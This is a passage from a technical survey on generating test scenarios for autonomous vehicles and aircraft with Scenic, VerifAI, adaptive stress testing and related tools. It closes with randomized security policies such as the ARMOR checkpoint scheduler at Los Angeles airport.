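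The difference grows when a soft requirement is hard to meet. If only one in 1,000 otherwise valid scenes met it, about 0.5% of the scenes generated under the thesis's definition would meet it, compared with at least 80% under the tool's procedure. The tool would be slower, however, because it would need to generate about 1,000 otherwise valid scenes to find each one that met the requirement.

### Rejection and pruning

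The example needs about 3.5 tries per scene on average, which takes a computer almost no time. But the number of tries multiplies as requirements accumulate, so ten independent requirements that each hold a quarter of the time would take about a million. If the requirements contradict each other, rejection sampling would run forever, so Scenic stops after a fixed number of tries by default.

Fremont reports that rejection sampling worked well for every scenario in his case study, but he also gives a two-line program on which it fails. The program places 30 cars in a congested intersection. Finding a single valid scene is a packing problem, and even very simple packing problems are NP-hard.

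Scenic reduces the number of rejections by pruning, which removes positions that can't lead to a valid scene before sampling starts. Fremont describes three methods:

- Containment: a car 2 meters wide can't have its center within 1 meter of the road's edge. On a road 7 meters wide, that rules out 2/7 of the positions.
- Orientation: suppose two cars must be within 30 meters of each other on roads that meet at right angles. The sampler can ignore any stretch of road that is more than 30 meters from a suitable crossroad.
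- Width: if the program places cars side by side, a narrow road can't hold them all. The sampler keeps only the parts of that road that are close enough to another road for the remaining cars.

Pruning doesn't change the program's distribution, because it removes only positions that Scenic would reject anyway. But it works only when Scenic can recognize the geometry, as when a position is drawn uniformly from a polygon. This requires the structure of every distribution to be known in advance, so Scenic doesn't allow random values to affect which statements run when it builds a scene. None of the three methods helps with the example's rules about seconds, which compare two numbers.

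### Behaviors and interrupts

The first version of Scenic described only still scenes. Version 2.0 added behaviors, which choose an agent's actions at each time step. The car in the example could use this one instead of simply following its lane:

```
behavior DriveAndBrake():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=car_speed)
    interrupt when (distance from self to walker) < 10:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
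```

The car follows its lane until it is within 10 meters of the pedestrian, then brakes fully. At each time step, Scenic checks the interrupt's condition and, if it holds, runs the braking code. Afterward, lane following resumes where it stopped. A behavior can have several interrupts, and later ones take precedence over earlier ones. An author can therefore write the normal behavior first and add exceptions without rewriting it.

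### Requirements that need a simulation

Scenic can check the example's original requirements before the simulation starts, but some requirements depend on what the agents do. Scenic's *Execution of Dynamic Scenarios* describes several kinds. Temporal requirements use operators such as "always" and "eventually". Monitors are programs that run alongside the simulation and check properties those operators can't express. A behavior can also have preconditions, which must hold when it starts, and invariants, which must hold while it runs. If any of these fails, Scenic rejects the whole simulation.

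Suppose the author adds `require always (distance from ego to walker) > 3`. Every initial scene satisfies this, but the car may not stop in time. If it brakes at 8 meters per second squared, it needs less than 2 meters to stop from 5 meters per second but 14 meters to stop from 15 meters per second. The faster car therefore hits the pedestrian, and Scenic discards the run. If the tester wants to evaluate the car's braking, this requirement removes the failures the test should find. The tester should use requirements to restrict the circumstances of the test and a separate specification to evaluate the result.

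"Always" here means at every time step. Scenic checks requirements every 0.1 seconds by default with the driving simulator CARLA, according to CARLA's documentation. A car at 15 meters per second travels 1.5 meters between checks, so Scenic can miss a brief violation.

Rejection sampling also takes much longer at this stage. If a simulation takes a minute and one in 100 meets the requirements, each accepted run takes about 100 minutes. Scenic used to allow up to 100 attempts from the same starting scene by default. Version 3 reduced this to one because, according to its release notes, later attempts might well fail in the same way.

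The old default, which allowed up to 100 attempts per scene, could also distort the distribution. Suppose two starting scenes are equally likely, but simulations succeed every time from the first and one time in ten from the second. The first scene should appear ten times as often among accepted runs, but under the old default both would appear about equally often.

The minimum for a soft requirement likewise applies to generated scenes, not completed simulations. In the example, about 87% of scenes put the pedestrian within three seconds. If half of the simulations run from those scenes failed a later requirement and all the others passed, that share would fall to about 76% among completed runs, below the requested 80%.

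### Composing scenarios

Scenic 2.1 completed a system for building large scenarios from smaller ones. An author can run a pedestrian crossing and a lane change at the same time, run one after the other, or have Scenic choose one at random with given weights. The `do shuffle` statement runs every sub-scenario once in random order. At each step, Scenic picks a remaining sub-scenario whose preconditions hold, and it rejects the simulation if there is none.

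This choice can distort the order just as masking distorts text. Suppose a shuffle contains A, B and C with equal weights, and C can start only after A has finished. The possible orders are ABC, ACB and BAC. Scenic first chooses between A and B with equal probability. If it chooses B, the rest of the order is forced, so BAC has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. Rejection sampling doesn't correct this bias because no run fails. To make the orders equally likely, a tester must give A a weight of 2 and B and C weights of 1.

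Version 3 replaced two-dimensional geometry with three-dimensional geometry. It checks collisions using objects' actual shapes instead of the boxes around them, and it accounts for objects that block the view of others. It also accepts any formula in linear temporal logic as a requirement, while earlier versions accepted only simple "always" and "eventually" conditions.

### What Scenic guarantees

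Every scene Scenic accepts meets the hard requirements it checks at that stage, and every accepted simulation meets the rest at each time step. Scenic does not make a comparable guarantee of variety. An improviser must keep each trace's probability between a floor and a cap, but Scenic's tests are only as varied as the distributions the programmer writes. If the programmer sets the speed to 10 instead of `Range(5, 15)`, every test uses the same speed.

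Capping the probability of each scene would not help, because the program draws from continuous ranges. Any exact gap has probability zero (or nearly zero, because computers round numbers), even if the range is only a millimeter wide.

Soft requirements can set a minimum frequency for a chosen feature. Adding `require[0.3] car_speed > 12` ensures that at least 30% of generated scenes have a car speed above 12. But Scenic chooses independently whether to enforce each soft requirement, so it can enforce two that conflict. Suppose a user wants speeds above 12 half the time and below 8 half the time. A single distribution can do both, and control improvisation with several soft constraints would find it. Scenic would enforce both requirements at once in a quarter of its attempts, and no speed can satisfy both. The user would have to write the two ranges into the program as alternatives.

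Scenario writers can also let an external search tool choose some parameters. Fremont and colleagues connect Scenic to VerifAI, one such tool, which can use the results of earlier simulations to favor values that lead to failures. The hard requirements still apply, but these parameters need not have a fixed distribution.

### Descriptions for a constraint solver

Another approach is to state what must happen in a test and let a solver find a way to make it happen. OpenSCENARIO 2.0, a standard from the industry body ASAM, provides actors and basic actions such as `vehicle.drive()`, which users combine in sequence or in parallel. Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast it with Scenic in *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*. Like some other scenario languages, OpenSCENARIO 2.0 is purely descriptive and leaves the method of generation to the user. Two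 tools could therefore follow the same description and produce very different mixes of tests.

Rong and colleagues generate scenarios as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5, turns a written description into routes and constraints, such as "the other car starts braking when both cars are 20 meters from the crossing point".
2. Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, finds a starting position, speeds, accelerations and timings that satisfy them. Each car stays on a fixed path, and its acceleration is constant within each segment of its motion.
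3. As the simulation runs, the solver repeatedly updates the other car's plan to account for what the car under test has done.

The third step matters because the tester doesn't control the car under test. In one scenario, another car should turn 50 meters in front of the tested car. If the plan is fixed, the other car turns while the tested car is still far away, but replanning makes it wait. Across four types of scenario with handwritten constraints, replanning raised the success rate by 23%. It made a significant difference in two of the four and did slightly worse in one, where the solver sometimes found no solution.

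The full method also outperformed a learned traffic simulator on 80 descriptions, 20 of which Rong and colleagues used for development. Each description involved only one other car, and all of them used the same map. The experiments didn't measure how realistic the traffic was.

A solver doesn't waste tries as rejection sampling does, but its solutions may not vary. Given the two requirements in the pedestrian example, it could return a speed of 5 and a gap of 10 every time. A tester can vary the parameters in the description, as Rong and colleagues do by running one scenario over a grid of distances. Another option would be to sample evenly among the solver's solutions, but in 2019 Fremont knew of no work that did this for nonlinear constraints on real numbers, which Scenic programs often contain.

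### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write Scenic programs from plain-language descriptions. A generated program may fail to compile, compile but not produce a valid simulation, or run but show something other than what the user asked for. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour, et al., 2025) cites a small model, fine-tuned for Scenic, whose programs compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% of those that compiled produced a valid simulation.

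In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model writes the program piece by piece, with similar code as examples. They tested it on 123 descriptions from crash data, vehicle regulations and a driving benchmark. They counted the programs that ran in the simulator, and a human evaluator scored how well the roads, signs, moving objects and other elements in those programs matched the description. The table compares their system with two earlier ones, all using Gemini 3 Flash. ChatScene assembles stored pieces of code, and Bauerfeind and colleagues' system writes the whole program at once.

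| System | Programs that ran | Average match among those | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| Bauerfeind and colleagues | 16% | 67% | 11% |

Without examples or other guidance, none of the model's programs ran. Examples of working code helped a great deal, but adding Scenic's documentation to the best setup reduced the share of programs that ran from 76% to 57%.

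The overall 58% score includes partial credit for the right road and weather even if the cars do the wrong thing, so it isn't the share of programs that were entirely correct. In Gao and colleagues' system, programs that ran scored 96% on weather and time of day and 91% on roads, but only 58% on moving objects, which are usually the point of the test. Counting programs that didn't run as zero lowers the moving-object score to about 44%.

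Giving a language model less freedom makes its output more reliable. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) have a model fill in a fixed form from a crash report and its sketch, and a template turns the form into a program. On 50 crashes, 99% of all entries and 97% of the entries about vehicles matched forms filled in by people.

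This measures how well the model fills in the form, which can't record everything about a crash. When a report omits a detail, the template supplies a default. An unknown speed becomes 10 meters per second, and vehicles whose relative direction is unknown travel toward each other, because that is the most dangerous arrangement. The resulting program will run but may not reproduce the actual crash.

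Another option is to have a person correct the draft. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to draft Scenic programs from collision reports. Each draft took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor changes.

Scenic can't detect when a valid requirement expresses the wrong condition. For example, `require always A implies B` means that B must hold whenever A does. With parentheses, `require (always A) implies B` means that if A holds throughout the simulation, B must hold at the start. Scenic accepts both and enforces whichever one the model wrote.

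The written description also rarely specifies a distribution. "A pedestrian steps out ahead of the car" could mean a gap of 10 to 50 meters or of 10 to 12, and the language model has to choose the range. Gao and colleagues score a scenario by comparing what it shows with its description, so a program with very narrow ranges could receive full marks.

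## Stress-testing autonomous systems with generated scenarios

A Scenic program defines a distribution over tests. VerifAI, the search tool that Scenic can connect to, runs the tests, checks the results and selects the next test. It works on driving software, aircraft controllers and other systems that a simulator can run. Its main use is falsification, which means searching for an input that makes the system under test violate its specification. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) treats the simulator as a black box, so the search doesn't depend on how the system works inside.

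### One pass through the loop

Take the earlier Scenic program that puts a pedestrian on the road ahead of a car. If the author writes `VerifaiRange(5, 15)` instead of `Range(5, 15)`, VerifAI chooses the car's speed. With the same change to the gap, a test runs as follows:

1. VerifAI's sampler picks a speed and a gap.
2. Scenic draws everything else at random, such as the place on the road, and checks the requirements. If the scene breaks one, the sampler receives a special value that marks a rejection.
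3. The simulator runs the scene, with the software under test driving the car.
4. A monitor scores the run. If the car must stay more than 3 meters from the pedestrian, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 3. A score of 0.5 is a narrow pass, and a score of −1 means that the car came within 2 meters.
5. VerifAI stores the values and the score in a table, and the sampler can use them to choose the next test.

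Unlike a plain pass or fail result, a score distinguishes passing tests by how close they came to failing, so the sampler has information to guide it even before the first failure.

In one of Dreossi and colleagues' tests, a car had to change lanes around a broken-down car and some traffic cones, using a neural network to judge its distance from the cones. The search could vary the broken-down car's color, as well as positions, speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the test car changed lanes too late and crashed.

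### Random and guided search

VerifAI's passive samplers don't use the scores. The simplest one draws tests at random from the program's distribution. Another follows a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that covers a range more evenly than random draws do.

Active samplers use the scores. Cross-entropy sampling divides each parameter's range into buckets and moves probability toward the buckets that produced failures. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of the score and uses it to pick the next test. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a bandit sampler, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each parameter, it picks the bucket with the highest value of

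share of tests that failed + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of tests so far and n is the number in that bucket. Suppose that after 100 tests, one bucket has 20 failures in 50 tests and another has none in 5. The first has a value of 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and the second has 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the sampler prefers the second, which it has hardly explored.

Viswanadha and colleagues compared the samplers on seven driving scenarios, with 30 minutes of testing for each. The bandit sampler found more failures than the Halton sampler and slightly fewer than cross-entropy. They judged from plots of the sampled points that the bandit sampler best balanced the number and variety of failures.

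They also looked for scenarios in which a car comes too close to all five other vehicles at an intersection. Cross-entropy, which treated this as a single goal, found none. The bandit sampler builds up from failures involving only some of the vehicles. It found a scenario with all five when it had a priority order among the vehicles and ran five simulations in parallel.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer a plane along a runway. The plane had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline and then had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. TaxiNet failed in 45% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9%. Plots of the scores showed that it had trouble with dim light in the early morning, the plane's own shadow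 on clear afternoons, and an intersection with another runway.

The researchers then retrained the network and ran a cross-entropy search for about 1,200 runs. The search gave 79% of its probability to starting points on one 200-meter stretch by the intersection, compared with 10% if the starting points were evenly spread. The network did perform worst there, but a tester who saw only these runs would learn little about most of the runway.

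Guided search also no longer samples from a stated distribution, so the share of failures it finds mostly reflects how well the search works. TaxiNet's 45%, by contrast, estimates how often it fails under the conditions in the Scenic program. Viswanadha and colleagues computed confidence intervals only for the Halton sampler, because the intervals assume random sampling, which a Halton sequence approximates.

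*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes importance sampling as a way to estimate the probability of rare failures. It can recover the failure rate under the program from tests that a search chose, by weighting each result to correct for how much the search changed that test's probability. If the search made a test eight times as likely as the program does, a failure on that test counts as one eighth of a failure. The search's probabilities must be known, and every possible failure must have some chance of appearing.

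### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures. An agent trained by reinforcement learning controls disturbances, such as sensor noise, at each step of the simulation. Its reward is higher when the run ends in a failure and when the disturbances are more probable.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find the most likely near-collisions in simulated encounters of two or three aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning identified more probable failures than a tree search did, and more efficiently. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applied it to ships.

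Most of this work on driving used simple academic models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. While another vehicle moved into or near the truck's lane, they added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared random noise, adaptive stress testing and a diffusion model (a generative network) that they repeatedly retrained on the most dangerous noise it had produced.

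| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

The run counts exclude training, which took another 1,000 runs for each of the two learned methods. Adaptive stress testing needed far fewer runs to produce collisions, but they tended to follow a single pattern, while the diffusion model's failures were more diverse.

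They were also much more probable, although finding probable failures is the stated purpose of adaptive stress testing. Part of the reason is the reward, which penalizes runs without a collision. A large penalty leads the agent to accept improbable noise to ensure a collision. When Warner and colleagues cut the penalty from 10,000 to 500 in a trial, the collision rate fell from 96% to 45% and the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,465. Other settings also affected the results. When the learning rate was too high or too low, only 3% of runs ended in a collision.

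### Retraining on failures

Developers can use failures as training data, and two early studies suggest that variety matters here too. In the 2019 paper on Scenic, Fremont and colleagues tested a neural network that finds cars in images, using scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. After training on 4,000 varied images, the network's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 85.7% at noon in sunshine but 72.8% at midnight in rain.

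Next they took 5,000 existing images, collected while the game's own drivers wandered around, and replaced 250 of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another. Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, averaged over eight training runs, and performance on the original kind of image didn't change.

The researchers also investigated a single image in which the network mistook one car for three. They wrote scenarios that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision was 80% when they varied the car's model and color but stayed at 51% when they varied the background, so the background was not the main cause. Further variations suggested that the errors came from cars being close to the camera and seen at a shallow angle. The researchers then replaced 400 of the original 4,000 training images and compared the results.

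| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failure | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Any car close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The broadest description of the failure helped most, and copies of the failure itself made the network worse.

TaxiNet showed a similar pattern. Training on new random images from the Scenic program raised its success rate from 55% to 82%. Fremont and colleagues then continued training with 20% more images. The success rate rose to 85% when the added images were random, stayed at 82% when they came from the cross-entropy search, and fell to 73% when they showed only the runway intersection. Training from scratch on a mixture that emphasized the intersection but kept the rest of the runway gave 86%, although the plane then tracked the centerline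 less well away from the emphasized stretches.

### From the simulator to a test track

A failure found in simulation may be an artifact of the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked for this using a real car, a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform, and a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. The car turned right at an intersection while the pedestrian started to cross, hesitated, and then continued. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before hesitating, and how long it waited.

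In 1,294 random simulations, the car came within 2.5 meters of the pedestrian, measured between their centers, about 2% of the time. The researchers selected seven of the simulated tests and ran each several times on the track.

| Result in simulation | Tests selected | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Narrowly safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

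The simulation therefore correctly predicted the result in 5 of the 8 runs it classified as unsafe and 14 of the 15 it classified as safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. With 2% of scenarios classified as unsafe in simulation, 23 randomly chosen tests would probably have included at most one of these, so the simulations were valuable for choosing which tests to run.

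The simulations were less reliable about the details. In one narrowly safe test, the smallest distance was 4.8 meters in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 meters in five track runs. The seven tests also don't represent all the simulated failures, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce some of them.

Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality by feeding the conditions they had recorded on the track back into the simulator. At the worst point, the simulated and real paths differed by about 5 to 11 on a measure that combines position error in meters and timing error in seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully model a slight uphill slope. Five simulations with identical settings also differed, because the driving software or its connection to the simulator was not deterministic. The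 researchers concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

### Combining tests with proofs

Testing the whole simulated system at random can provide guarantees about it, but slowly. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) splits the system into components and writes a contract for each, which states what the component will do under given assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be random tests, a computer-checked proof, or an explicit assumption.

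The main example is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees that it is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too. This argument covers 35% of the scenes without simulation, so all the testing can go to the other 65%.

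ScenicProver then combines the evidence into one bound. If the distance estimate is accurate with probability at least p1 and the brakes work with probability at least p2, both hold with probability at least p1 + p2 − 1, even if the two kinds of failure are related. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their confidence levels multiply, so two bounds with 99.9% confidence each give a combined bound with 99.8% confidence.

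After eight hours of testing, ScenicProver showed with 99.8% confidence that the simulated car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. For a drone that flies along a wall in wind, the proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the scenes and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Since the proof checker verifies them, the result doesn't depend on trusting Claude Code.

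Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes perform as required at least 99% of the time, so no amount of testing could raise the overall bound for the car above 99%. The bound also requires the tests to be independent random draws from the Scenic program, which rules out samplers that use feedback. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

### Benchmarks and connected cars

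A car can break many rules besides the one against collisions, and some matter more than others. Chang and colleagues built their benchmark, ScenicRules, around 19 rules in order of priority, from avoiding collisions to keeping passengers comfortable. Each broken rule adds to a severity score, and it adds more if more rules rank below it. When they used the rules to choose between pairs of recorded paths, the choice matched human judges' preference 81% of the time. Individual judges typically agreed with the group about 84% of the time.

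The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 based on collision reports. Chang and colleagues selected the common ones from several thousand combinations of maneuvers and positions, so that every combination differs from at least one selected scenario in at most two features. They tested two driving programs with 30 bandit-guided runs per scenario. The table gives the average severity, from 0 if the program breaks no rules to 1 if it breaks all of them.

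| Scenarios | Hand-written planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The planner did better in common scenarios and the learned policy in near-accidents, so which program looks safer depends on the mix of scenarios. Between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule, though it could be a minor one, such as keeping to the center of the lane.

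Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, connected Scenic to Autoware, open-source driving software that runs on real vehicles. They tested Autoware at an intersection where buildings hide oncoming traffic. A run counted as an edge case if two vehicles passed through the same point less than 2 seconds apart, or if at some moment they were less than 3 seconds from colliding at their current speeds. Edge cases occurred in 10 of 25 runs when Scenic placed the other vehicle anywhere on its approach lane, and in 20 of 25 when it placed the vehicle near the intersection and released it as the test car approached.

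As with guided search, the gain came with less variety. All 20 edge cases were close crossings, while the 10 from the broader program included close crossings, predicted collisions and combinations of the two. Generating a scene took less than a tenth of a second and simulating it took about two minutes, so a faster sampler would have sped up the tests very little.

Ito and Azumi also gave Autoware data about hidden vehicles, as roadside sensors might. In scenarios where another car ran a red light, collisions fell from 39 in 50 runs without this data to 20 in 50 with it. The simulated data had no delays or errors, so real sensors might help less.

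### Unavoidable and unrealistic failures

A scenario can satisfy every requirement in the program and still produce failures that are not the fault of the software under test. Most of the remaining collisions in Ito and Azumi's tests happened because the other cars never yielded. In four of the nine collisions that Warner and colleagues' diffusion model found, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) identifies test cases that have no safe way to proceed.

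For fixed starting conditions, the tester can exclude impossible situations in advance. The TaxiNet study, for example, used ranges from which the plane could always reach the centerline in time. This isn't enough when another vehicle acts during the test, because that vehicle can create an impossible situation later.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, address this by checking each collision afterward. They train an adversarial car to cause collisions, but it earns the full reward only if it left a safe distance when it cut in or braked. For a car at speed v behind a slower one at speed u, both able to brake at 5 meters per second squared, that distance in meters is

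(v² − u²)/10 + 0.2v + 5.

When the tested car is traveling at 25 meters per second and the adversary at 20, the safe distance is 32.5 meters. If the adversary cuts in 20 meters ahead and the cars collide, the failure doesn't count against the tested software. A collision is the software's fault if the adversary cuts in 40 meters ahead and then brakes only while the gap is still safe. The 0.2 in the formula is a reaction time in seconds, so the standard suits a computer. A person who needs one second to react would travel 20 meters farther before braking.

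After training the adversary, Humeniuk and colleagues replayed its successful maneuvers from different starting positions and speeds, which produced 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. They grouped about 200 distinct failures of each driving program into about 12 patterns. All the failures occurred on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car.

Assigning responsibility can take more than a distance formula. In one scenario that Chang and colleagues compared with human judgments, several pedestrians walked close to a car. The default rules favored swerving to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem.

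A test suite needs easier scenarios as well as the hardest ones in which failure is avoidable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that automated drivers can pass a critical test and fail a less critical one.

An avoidable failure can still be too unlikely to matter. According to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), testers who use simulation generally choose scenario parameters themselves instead of deriving them from crash records. Reconstructing reported collisions, as Chang and colleagues do, ensures that each scenario resembles at least one real collision. Recording real traffic is slower. Ito and Azumi cite a project in which cameras and other sensors monitored intersections for about six months and captured 24 edge cases.

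Another option is to search within a model of realistic behavior. STRIVE, which Ito and Azumi describe, looks for collisions by adjusting the inputs of a traffic model learned from real driving. Adaptive stress testing uses a probability model for the same purpose, so a scenario counts as likely only according to that model. Warner and colleagues set the truck's sensor noise to the largest errors that a sensor specification would allow, rather than measuring the actual errors. Their results therefore show what could go wrong with a sensor that barely meets the specification, and a better sensor should cause fewer collisions.

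## Randomizing an agent so that opponents cannot exploit it

Guards and game players randomize because an opponent is trying to predict them, whereas testers do it to find more of the ways a system can fail. How much randomizing helps against an opponent depends on what the opponent stands to gain, which neither a cap on each trace's probability nor a minimum entropy accounts for.

Suppose a guard can cover only one of two sites each night. A thief who picks the unguarded site gains 1 at the first site or 3 at the second, and a thief who runs into the guard gets nothing. The thief has learned the guard's policy from weeks of watching, but doesn't know the outcome of tonight's random draw, and so goes wherever the expected gain is higher.

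| Chance that the guard covers the second site | Thief's expected gain at the first site | Thief's expected gain at the second site | Guard concedes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The coin flip is the most random policy, but it concedes twice as much as the best one. It even concedes more than the completely predictable policy of always covering the second site.

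The guard cannot hold the thief's expected gain below 0.75. A thief who picks the first site three quarters of the time expects 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 if the guard is at the second site, and 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 if the guard is at the first. The guard's best policy is called a minimax strategy because it minimizes the opponent's maximum gain. Here it has to be mixed, meaning that the guard chooses at random, because always guarding the same site lets the thief gain at least 1.

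The exploitability of a policy is how much more it concedes than an optimal policy would. It is 0.75 for the coin flip and 0.25 for the guard who always covers the second site. For a pair of policies, π1 for the first player and π2 for the second, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

1/2 × (max over π1′ of J(π1′, π2) − min over π2′ of J(π1, π2′)),

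where J is the first player's expected gain and the second player's expected loss. This is the average gain of an opponent who plays each role half the time and always makes the best possible response. If it is zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average.

A randomness constraint can rule out the minimax strategy. A cap of 1/2 on the probability of each site forces the guard to choose the two sites with equal probability, and a cap of 0.6 makes the guard concede at least 1.2. Any cap of 3/4 or more permits the minimax strategy, but the guard must still know the sites' values to find it.

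### What a cap proves to an attacker

A cap of rho on each trace's probability works against an opponent who gains only by guessing the whole trace and gains the same from every trace. Any single guess is correct with probability at most rho. Choosing the guess at random doesn't help, because the chance of success is then an average of probabilities that are all at most rho. With k different guesses, the chance that one is correct is at most k × rho. For the patrol drone with its cap of 1 in 1,950, ten guesses per patrol succeed at most about once in 195 patrols. These limits hold however clever the opponent is and however well they know the policy, as long as they can't learn or predict the random draws.

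But the opponent may need to know only a feature that many traces share, such as the two-room robot's choice of room. An observer who has seen the start of a trace may also be able to predict the rest.

Two hypothetical robots, Ash and Birch, each spend the morning in one room and the afternoon in another. Ash picks evenly among 16 fixed pairs of rooms, each with a different morning room. Birch picks its morning room evenly from four and then its afternoon room evenly from four others. Both have 16 equally likely traces, so both satisfy a cap of 1/16 on the probability of any trace and have 4 bits of entropy. But an opponent who knows how the robots choose and sees where they are in the morning can predict Ash's afternoon room with certainty, and has only a 1 in 4 chance of guessing Birch's.

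If the observed beginning had probability p, the cap on the complete trace's probability rises from rho to rho/p. The beginning has probability 1/16 for Ash and 1/4 for Birch, so their caps rise to 1 and 1/4. Sometimes the hard constraints make this predictability unavoidable. A drone that must visit five locations exactly once has 120 possible orders, but after four visits the last location is certain.

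The cap in reactive control improvisation also applies to complete traces, so it doesn't prevent this kind of prediction either.

### Unknown attackers and a minimum reward

The guard needed to know what the thief wanted, whereas the drones in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (2006), by Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, monitor a humanitarian crisis and face enemies with unknown aims and abilities. The researchers assume the worst case, in which the enemy knows the policy and can work out the drone's current state. The designer sets a minimum expected reward, for example for the area surveyed, and maximizes the entropy of the drone's actions subject to that minimum. The researchers justify this with a result from information theory that the average number of observations an enemy needs to identify the next action is at least the action's entropy.

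The simplest algorithm mixes the policy with the highest reward and a random policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. If their rewards are 30 and 18 and the designer will accept 27, the random policy gets a weight of (30 − 27)/(30 − 18) = 1/4. A second algorithm, BRLP, sets a minimum probability for each action in each state, equal to a fraction of its probability under the random policy, and uses binary search to find the fraction that gives the required reward. In an experiment, BRLP had an entropy of 6.82 at a reward of 25.57. The simpler algorithm would have had an entropy of about 6 at that reward, judging by its results at higher and lower rewards.

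The minimum reward can help limit exploitation. If the guard's reward is the value of the site it covers, a minimum of 2 leads to the coin flip and a minimum of 2.5 leads to the minimax strategy. But the method doesn't provide a way to find the 2.5. The designer would have to solve the game first, and could then use the solution directly.

### Randomized checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

*Security via Strategic Randomization*, from CREATE, a research center at the University of Southern California, describes this work as one of two approaches. CREATE uses entropy when it has no information about the adversary. When it has some, it treats security as a game in which the defender moves first by committing to a policy. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007) point out in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* that adversaries can often observe the defender's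 mixed strategy before they choose their own. A game with this order of moves is called a Stackelberg game. In the Bayesian version, the defender doesn't know which of several types of attacker will come, but has a probability for each.

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on these games, to randomize the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. Officers can adjust or override the schedule to suit local conditions (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*). An officer who often moves the same checkpoint for convenience could make it predictable again, so the program warns users when their changes reduce the randomization (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*).

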